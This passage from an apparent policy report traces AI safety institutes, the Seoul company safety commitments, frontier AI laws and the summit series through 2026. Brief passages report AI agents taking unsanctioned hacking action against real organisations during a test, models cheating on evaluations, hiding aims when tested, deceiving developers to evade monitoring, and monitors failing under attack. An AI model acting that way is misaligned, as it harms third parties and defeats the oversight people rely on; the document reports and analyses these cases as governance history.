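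Britain's institute, however, kept working on loss of control after it was renamed. In August 2024, before the renaming, it was planning research on how a developer might argue that an advanced model was safe, with a focus on loss of control. A month after the renaming, it published its approach to "misuse and loss of control", and in April 2025 it published a benchmark for whether AI systems can copy themselves. By February 2026, a funding coalition it had organised had £27 million for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, and had chosen its first 60 projects. In July 2026, its researchers described testing whether the monitors that frontier companies use on their own AI agents would fail under attack.

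The institute continued to work on more than weapons after "security" replaced "safety" in its name. It has studied how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and how to stop AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It has published little on biased hiring or lending, but that was also true before the name change.

The American institute's mandate changed too. At launch it included guidance on privacy and algorithmic discrimination. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also guard against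 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave the centre five areas of focus, which include the spread of American AI and competition with China but not loss of control.

Much of the daily work nevertheless continued. By June 2026 the centre had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing before release, and it had renegotiated its earlier ones, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In July it and the British institute tested the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such tests suit both mandates, since a government might assess a Chinese model out of fear for public safety or out of rivalry.

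A February 2025 partnership with the company Scale AI has also continued through both renamings. In October 2026 it produced 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, and the best answered around 67% correctly. Models that recognised a question as possibly dangerous still usually answered it, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

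The network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the speed of AI development, and said that Britain would become the network's coordinator. Members with different aims can work together on measurement. Britain's AI minister spoke of building public trust, while NIST (2026), whose centre had hosted the meeting, said that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

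### Late 2026

The American centre is struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that it has had no permanent head since a director resigned after a few months, and that the previous one lasted only days. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. A few weeks earlier, the Canadian institute had urged evaluators to share as much as they safely could. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political advisers will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money.

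It still publishes guidance. In November it released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Its guidance also covers control again. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October for preparing for and responding to agents that escape control. By then AI agents had demonstrated this danger, which the phrase "demonstrable risks" may once have seemed to exclude.

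Britain's institute is better funded than the American centre, whose $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies a British budget of about $80 million. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. That is more than the total Araujo and colleagues had recorded for the years to 2030. The money was part of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented as a way both to unlock AI's opportunities and to keep the country safe. The institute has also become more outspoken, and in November its directors published an open letter to the prime minister, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

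But in 2026 the institute had an accident of the kind it studies. During a routine test of hacking skills, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and investigated why the model had behaved this way. The incident was far less serious than the catastrophe people feared in 2023, but it shows that testing for loss of control carries some risk of causing it, even when experts run the tests.

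The tests are also becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so the tests could miss dangerous abilities. In July the British institute reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

Seth and Sankarapu explain why better tests of behaviour cannot fully solve this. A model that hides an aim whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had the aim. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, but they want outside testers to be able to examine a model's internal workings too. They concede that the methods for doing this are immature. The British institute has worked on such methods since at least 2025, but to use them on a company's best model, it would need access that outside testers do not routinely get.

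All these bodies have survived the decline of the Bletchley framing, but they have kept it to different degrees. The British institute kept nearly all of it, and studied loss of control throughout the period when ministers preferred to talk about growth. The report kept the framing but lost US backing. The network kept its members by concentrating on methods. The American centre has the same budget but a different purpose, and its renewed interest in control probably has more to do with the incidents of 2026 than with anything agreed in 2023. Its future may depend on Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law.

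## From company pledges in Seoul to binding law

The safety institutes can test a model but cannot block its release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to hold back any model that they could not make safe enough. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company also agreed to decide in advance how much risk was too much and to publish its decision before the Paris summit of February 2025. These commitments went well beyond the testing arrangement that companies had accepted at Bletchley.

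Ten of the first signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks of this kind. The other signatories had to write one.

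### The eight clauses

| Clause | What each company promised | Where it kept room for manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before deploying it | Before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without safeguards, and check whether a model has crossed them | The company sets the thresholds, with its government's input "as appropriate" |
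| III | To explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | The company chooses the safeguards |
| IV | To proceed only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds | The company makes that assessment |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | No test of "sufficient" |
| VII | To publish how it is carrying out the commitments | Exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
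| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to judge its risks and its compliance | "If at all" |

Clause II is fairly demanding. A company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The strongest promise is in Clause IV, where companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Several participants at Bletchley had wanted "gates" before deployment, and this clause commits companies to one.

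Each company chooses its own threshold, tests its own model and interprets the result. A developer that sets its threshold very high could comply with clause IV for years without giving up any product. Clause VIII is even weaker, because a company could satisfy it by truthfully reporting that no outsiders take part.

The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published the changes and their reasons. Several companies later had trouble meeting that condition.

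### The ministers' promise

The companies referred to "severe risks" without naming any. The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model might pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.

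At Bletchley, governments had said only that they were "especially concerned" about biotechnology. The Seoul wording specifies what type of user and roughly how much help would be a concern, although the ministers did not define "meaningfully". It does not cover help for a state's own weapons programme, on which the ministers only referred to existing treaties.

They also described loss of control more concretely than the Bletchley Declaration had. A model might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

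The ministers then planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made this sound firmer, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

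The companies' pledge partly depended on this work, because clause II says their thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. A common threshold for help with biological weapons would have given outsiders a standard to compare with the companies' own thresholds.

The ministers do not appear to have produced an agreed set of thresholds. An updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes two official texts on thresholds, the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, and both leave it to the developer to define them. The safety institutes' joint guidance of July 2026 deals only with measurement. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but no agreement among them has replaced the companies' own thresholds.

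### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, and still 12 in December. The 12 companies make up 60% of the 20 signatories and include ten of the original 16.

Six companies had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

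All three Chinese signatories are among the six, and two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. The promise to publish has therefore produced no information about how Chinese companies would handle a dangerous model. Mistral's absence is awkward because its home country, France, hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

Companies had carried out an earlier set of voluntary pledges just as unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assessed 16 companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%.

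A company can also publish a framework that omits what it promised to include. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So at the end of 2025, on a fairly generous reading, six of the 20 signatories had written the main elements of clauses II and IV into their frameworks.

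### How good the frameworks were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria that the researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

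These scores do not measure whether companies kept the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard, and aviation has had decades to develop its practices. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That comparison is more damaging to the companies because it includes only practices that at least one of them has already put in writing.

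Some results bear on what the companies promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify. Most used words like "severe" without saying what would qualify. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. No framework committed its company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

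The scores measure companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which assessed a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The first measure could understate or overstate how careful a company is, depending on how well its framework is written.

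### One danger, several thresholds

Eleven of the 12 frameworks cover biological weapons, with Cohere's the exception, so they offer a good test of whether the companies drew the line in the same place. The versions that METR quotes from 2025 differ in what they compare a model with:

- Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
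- OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind asked whether a model would add to the expected harm in "reference scenarios", compared with a world without generative AI.
- Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks it had described.

All of these thresholds are easier to test than the ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist". Evaluators can give one group of novices a model, give another group only ordinary sources, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. Anthropic ran similar trials, among other tests, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The thresholds also led to public warnings. OpenAI reported that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

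But the ministers' single phrase had become several thresholds, and a model can cross one without crossing another. If a new model gives novices a great deal of help, and a rival's model already gives them just as much, the new model could cross OpenAI's threshold, because neither model existed in 2021, but stay below Meta's, because its help is not unique.

When a model approaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous material, and pays outsiders to look for ways around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the company had met a goal to build an automated system that finds such weaknesses at least as well as all those outsiders combined. The company had compared the system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers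 between April and September.

A safeguard like this is the first measure in the sequence that could itself prevent someone from getting help with a weapon, which a phrase in a declaration or a threshold cannot do. But it applies only to one company's models, and that company both set the goal and decided that it had met it.

### Promises that got weaker

xAI was one of two companies that rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. In February 2025 it published a draft committing it to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In the final version, published that August, xAI wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it removed both the commitment to outside testing and the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking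 tests. It released the model without the usual public report on its testing, despite having promised to share its results.

Google DeepMind's framework became less specific about biological weapons. It used to mention help with a self-replicating agent and now refers to the "reference scenarios" described above. For AI that speeds up AI research, the company replaced a numerical example (a doubling of the recent rate of progress) with "substantially accelerating". It also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

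Several companies have provisions like the last one, and the case for them is reasonable. If a dangerous capability is already widely available, a careful company that withholds its own model protects nobody and loses customers. But each company then measures itself against the others, so when one lowers its standards, the others may lower theirs without breaking any promise.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Seoul commitments require companies to explain publicly any change in their approach, so xAI and Google DeepMind seem to have fallen short on that point. Some of the changes may still have been sensible, and companies may have stronger rules internally than they publish.

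In February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of its framework that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it published its reasoning at length. Publishing the reasoning fits the openness expected under the Seoul commitments, but removing the pause commitment is hard to reconcile with clause IV, which has no exception for a company whose rivals do not pause. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its later revisions. Anthropic describes the policy as a "voluntary framework".

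On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was to last six weeks, but the company might extend it in January if it was not satisfied with its progress (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

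The pause shows that a leading company can hold back a model without a government order. It is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments work, because Anthropic had already given up its promise to pause alone, and the company remains free to decide differently next time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not think such decisions should be left to companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay proposing principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer puts in place and how it tests them.

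### What became law

By late 2026 the EU and three American states had laws on frontier AI. The states were California, New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The European, Californian and New York rules have similar outlines but differ greatly in force.

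| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | "Systemic" risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes | Nearly the same as California |
| Main duty | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable risk tiers | Publish a framework and comply with it; report critical safety incidents | Publish a framework; register; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
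| Enforcement | European Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Starts | Fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU code is technically voluntary. Signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding and carries fines for violations.

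The code also stays closest to the Seoul commitments. Developers must define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This closely follows clause IV, but a regulator can now ask how the company reached its judgement.

Neither California's law nor New York's turned the companies' promise not to release a model that is too dangerous into a general legal duty.

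One route to catastrophe listed in the New York law is a model that gives expert-level help to create or release a biological weapon, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). This provision improves on the ministers' phrase because it specifies a number of casualties, it applies no matter who receives the help, and a state can enforce it. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere and lawful activities of the federal government, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

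In California, a company must comply with the framework it has published. Suppose a developer finds that its new model crosses its own threshold for biological weapons. Releasing the model could bring a fine if the framework rules out release until safeguards work, but the company can release it immediately if the framework says only that it "may consider" a delay. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

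A law of this kind exposes companies to liability for firm promises but not for vague ones, which gives them a reason to be vague. They may already be adjusting. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the voluntary policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep a legal document apart from a policy that it continues to revise, but the more ambitious promises were in the policy it calls voluntary.

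Incident reporting is a more useful addition, which the Seoul commitments did not require. In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury. According to IRMI's insurance industry guide, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if nobody has been harmed. For biological weapons, they must report only once a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, so a failed safeguard may go unreported until then.

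The public will learn less than the state. New York has exempted the reports from its public records law, and its officials will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2028, as IRMI explains. This protects trade secrets and avoids revealing weaknesses to attackers. It also means outsiders may be unable to tell which company had the incident, or whether it had broken its framework.

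### How the penalties shrank

Both American laws were weakened before they became law. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Another amendment stopped the public from seeing companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and companies now send summaries confidentially to the state's emergency services office.

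New York's bill was also weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 with fines a tenth as large, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The amendments broadened the law in one respect, lowering the threshold for a covered disaster from at least 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

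A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe and up to $1 million per violation in California, which is about ten minutes of its revenue. It might worry more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit that cites a proven violation, than about the Californian fine.

New York has one stronger tool. Under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of oversight costs. The state can therefore bar a company from this work for failing to file or pay, but this section does not let it do so on the grounds that a test found a model dangerous.

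New York is at least preparing to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit and the new office opened its registration portal. The unit's lawyers will be able to sue over missing reports and over materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework. The power to sue over false statements matters because in 2025 a company that misdescribed its compliance risked little beyond its reputation.

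### What the drafters took from Seoul

All three sets of rules rely on a document in which a developer describes its own thresholds and safeguards. This approach seems similar to the Seoul commitments, but with oversight by a regulator. The evidence that legislators drew on Seoul is much stronger for Europe than for America.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) states that the EU code and other initiatives "have built" on commitments from the earlier summits. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's 30 authors, helped lead the drafting of the code, so the group was in a position to know. But they were arguing for the summits to continue, which gave them a reason to stress the summits' influence. They wrote before the Paris summit, when the code was still a draft, and they do not say which commitments the drafters used. The claim is still believable because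 the code resembles the summit commitments on measurable thresholds and on when to stop.

California's documents point to a local source for the idea of making developers write safety plans. SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, had been before the legislature since February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so the idea did not reach California from Seoul. After vetoing SB 1047 later that year, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to write a report on frontier AI policy. The California Legislature cites that report in the findings at the start of SB 53, and the bill's supporters described one of its provisions as "recommended by the Report".

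Seoul may have influenced California's SB 53 indirectly, through companies' behaviour. The law requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". By 2025 there was something like an industry practice, because 12 companies had published frameworks, most of them after signing in Seoul. This influence is plausible, but the bill's findings do not draw this connection.

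New York almost certainly copied wording from California's SB 53. In that bill, legislators declared their intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The same sentence appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with "but" changed to "and".

Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit and announced the companies' commitments, but was slower to legislate. The Labour government elected that July promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models. A year later, as Ritchie and colleagues noted, it had not done so.

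## How the agenda widened in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the Seoul summit, where companies signed safety pledges, leaders agreed that safety was one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Nine months later France held an "AI Action Summit", and a year after that India held an "AI Impact Summit" whose declaration did not mention safety. Nobody formally decided to change the agenda, and the series has no membership rules and no secretariat or permanent committee that could make such a decision.

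### What a host controls

Each host draws up the agenda and the guest list. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, found that each summit's focus had "largely followed the host country's national priorities". They pointed out that the hosts of the early summits knew a good deal about the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts might not. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded after Paris that a host's commitment, resources and priorities decide whether a summit succeeds.

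A head of government who can shape a summit around national needs has a reason to put time and prestige into it and to press other leaders for commitments. Velasco and colleagues think this helps explain why the early summits achieved so much without any formal structure. But the same freedom meant that Rishi Sunak's choice of subject did not bind the next host.

An early comparison suggests how much the host matters. Six weeks after Bletchley, 29 countries met in New Delhi under the Global Partnership on AI, one of the forums Britain had left to deal with present harms. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper critical of the safety agenda, describes their declaration as more "pro-innovation" than Bletchley's and says it hints that some compromises on safety might be necessary. Neither more participants nor fading concern explains the difference, since about as many countries took part as at Bletchley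 and little time had passed. The comparison is imperfect, because the partnership did not include China and had always had a broader remit.

Later hosts also had new reasons to use their freedom differently from Sunak. The guest lists grew to include governments with other priorities, and governments came to see AI as an economic prize.

### Seoul adds two goals

In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders from ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". By inclusivity they meant, among other things, narrowing the digital divides between and within countries and promoting linguistic and gender diversity. They also wanted AI to help with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. CEPA describes Seoul as the point when the summits moved beyond frontier laboratories to how countries use AI across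 the economy.

The ministers who met the next day still put safety first. In their statement, they called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", from current models as well as frontier ones. Kamala Harris had used almost the same phrase in London six months earlier to argue that Britain's focus was too narrow. But the ministers also described biological weapons and loss of control more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley.

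The Seoul summit widened the agenda but kept the original subject. It could do both partly because the work was split among several documents. The leaders signed a short, broad text, the ministers dealt with the details, and the companies made their own pledges. Britain also co-chaired the summit, and the participants were the same 28 as at Bletchley. But once the leaders had given three goals equal standing, a later host could concentrate on innovation or inclusivity and still claim to be continuing the series.

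### Paris and the investment race

France held the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-host. More than 1,000 people took part. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the programme's five themes as work, trust, public interest AI, global governance, and innovation and culture. Safety, which had given the first summit its name, came mainly under "trust".

The largest announcements were investment plans. France presented one worth €109 billion, and the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aimed to raise €200 billion. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had announced Stargate, a private American project that aimed to invest $500 billion. According to CEPA, spending plans and rollout targets dominated the main stage, and the summit became a contest over who could pay for computing power and get AI into industry.

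Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended all four summits. In the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he attributes the change in Paris to Europe's reputation. He says strict data protection law had given the impression that Europeans saw themselves primarily as regulators, and the French wanted to show that European companies could be closer to the frontier and share in the profits. This is one participant's interpretation, but the announcements fit it well.

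J. D. Vance, the US vice president, gave the best-remembered speech in Paris. He told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Brookings quotes him dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". He also criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" of technology and warned against cooperating with China.

Vance mainly argued that a country that slows down for safety may lose the industry, along with its jobs and military advantages, to one that does not. This is a serious concern, and the British government had accepted a version of it in 2023, but it has no bearing on how likely the dangers are. Vance did not engage with the long report on AI's risks that Yoshua Bengio's team had published the month before.

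### Two refusals to sign

Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the summit's final statement, which deals only with civil uses of AI. The statement opens by calling the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift". The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise work on access, jobs and energy use. By Down To Earth's first count, 58 countries signed. China signed, although Ritchie and colleagues note that it had not done so in Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

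The American and British governments refused to sign the statement for different reasons. The Americans objected that it would slow innovation, which matched Vance's speech. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security. CEPA reports the two refusals together, as an argument that the statement would slow innovation and did not do enough on security.

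Neither explanation is entirely convincing. The statement bound nobody, so it could not have done much to slow American companies. And a year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security. Perhaps British ministers had decided by then that refusing to sign achieved little.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, as did experts in a Euronews article. Amodei wanted the next summit to deal with security risks and economic disruption. The Euronews headline, listed in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, begins "Devoid of any meaning". The publication Transformer later wrote that President Macron had dropped the safety focus. Unions and rights groups had earlier called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity for nearly the opposite reason.

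The harsher critics of the Paris summit overlook a few useful things. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the summit, and without a summit there would have been no deadline. The OECD also used the summit to launch a reporting system, described by Brookings, under which companies disclose how they follow the G7's voluntary code for advanced AI. Cuéllar mentions ROOST, a philanthropic project that builds free safety tools for smaller companies. All of these were peripheral to the summit, though, and Transformer's description of the main proceedings seems fair.

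### New Delhi as a trade show

The exact attendance at New Delhi seems to be unknown, but by any of the available figures it was more than a thousand times that of Bletchley. Indian officials expected 250,000 people. Visitors from Brookings put the number at 300,000, and Cuéllar put it at 500,000. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 "recorded participants". Some of these figures may count visits rather than visitors.

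Brookings reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, called the crowd a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Earlier summits had admitted policymakers and specialists. At this one, Cuéllar met students, founders of small companies and officials from Indian states, who wanted to talk about crop yields, public services and how AI would affect their jobs.

Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that the New Delhi summit had three aims: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. The summit had seven working groups, which the Indian government called "chakras". One covered safety, and the others covered subjects ranging from energy efficiency to scientific research.

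The Indian government had strong economic reasons for this agenda. In a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, Krishnan said AI was probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) adds a more defensive reason, that AI may automate much of the office work that huge numbers of people at India's technology companies do for foreign clients. The government therefore has reason to fear falling behind in AI at least as much as it fears AI itself.

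Other governments came to the summit to sell their technology. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the government delegations that "the gold standard in AI is made in America" and offered American chips and models as a route to "strategic autonomy". Nolan (2026) reported the outcome for Fortune in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, under a headline that gave equal prominence to the declaration and a "$200 billion boost".

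### What governments and companies signed

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, slightly more than earlier counts, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States.

Such broad agreement was possible because the declaration requires so little of its signatories. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in it but never in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. The governments mostly "take note of" projects that other people will run, such as a collection of successful uses of AI and a network of scientific institutions. They address danger by writing that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and by recommending industry-led measures, technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation". The working group on the subject was called Safe and Trusted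 AI, but the corresponding part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

This helps to explain why the United States signed after refusing in Paris. Kratsios told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", but Brookings suggests it may still accept explicitly non-binding cooperation. The removal of the word "safe" may also have helped, given Vance's earlier remarks about safety, though there is no direct evidence that American negotiators asked for the change.

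The working group produced two things of its own, the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on the issues a national AI policy should cover. The Commons is an online collection of tests, benchmarks and advice for people deploying AI, particularly where money or data are scarce. Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian computer scientist who chaired the group, described both in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a Carnegie India podcast. The Commons did not get enough money to develop anything itself, so for now it will gather other people's work. Only 22 countries endorsed the guidance note, even though it recommends no particular rules. Ravindran thought almost none of its supporters would have accepted a note that did.

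Leading AI companies also agreed in New Delhi to consider the needs of the Global South, and to track and publish figures on how people use their models. These figures could help governments learn which jobs AI is changing, since the companies currently hold most of the information about where people use it. But Ravindran said the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight", and two companies still declined to sign.

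In New Delhi, companies promised to provide statistics, whereas in Seoul they had promised to hold back any model they could not make safe.

### Counting words in the declarations

The table shows how often five words appear in the main text of the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul leaders' declaration, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. The counts exclude titles but include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based". The Paris figures are approximate.

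| Word | Bletchley (2023) | Seoul (2024) | Paris (2025) | New Delhi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Development | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

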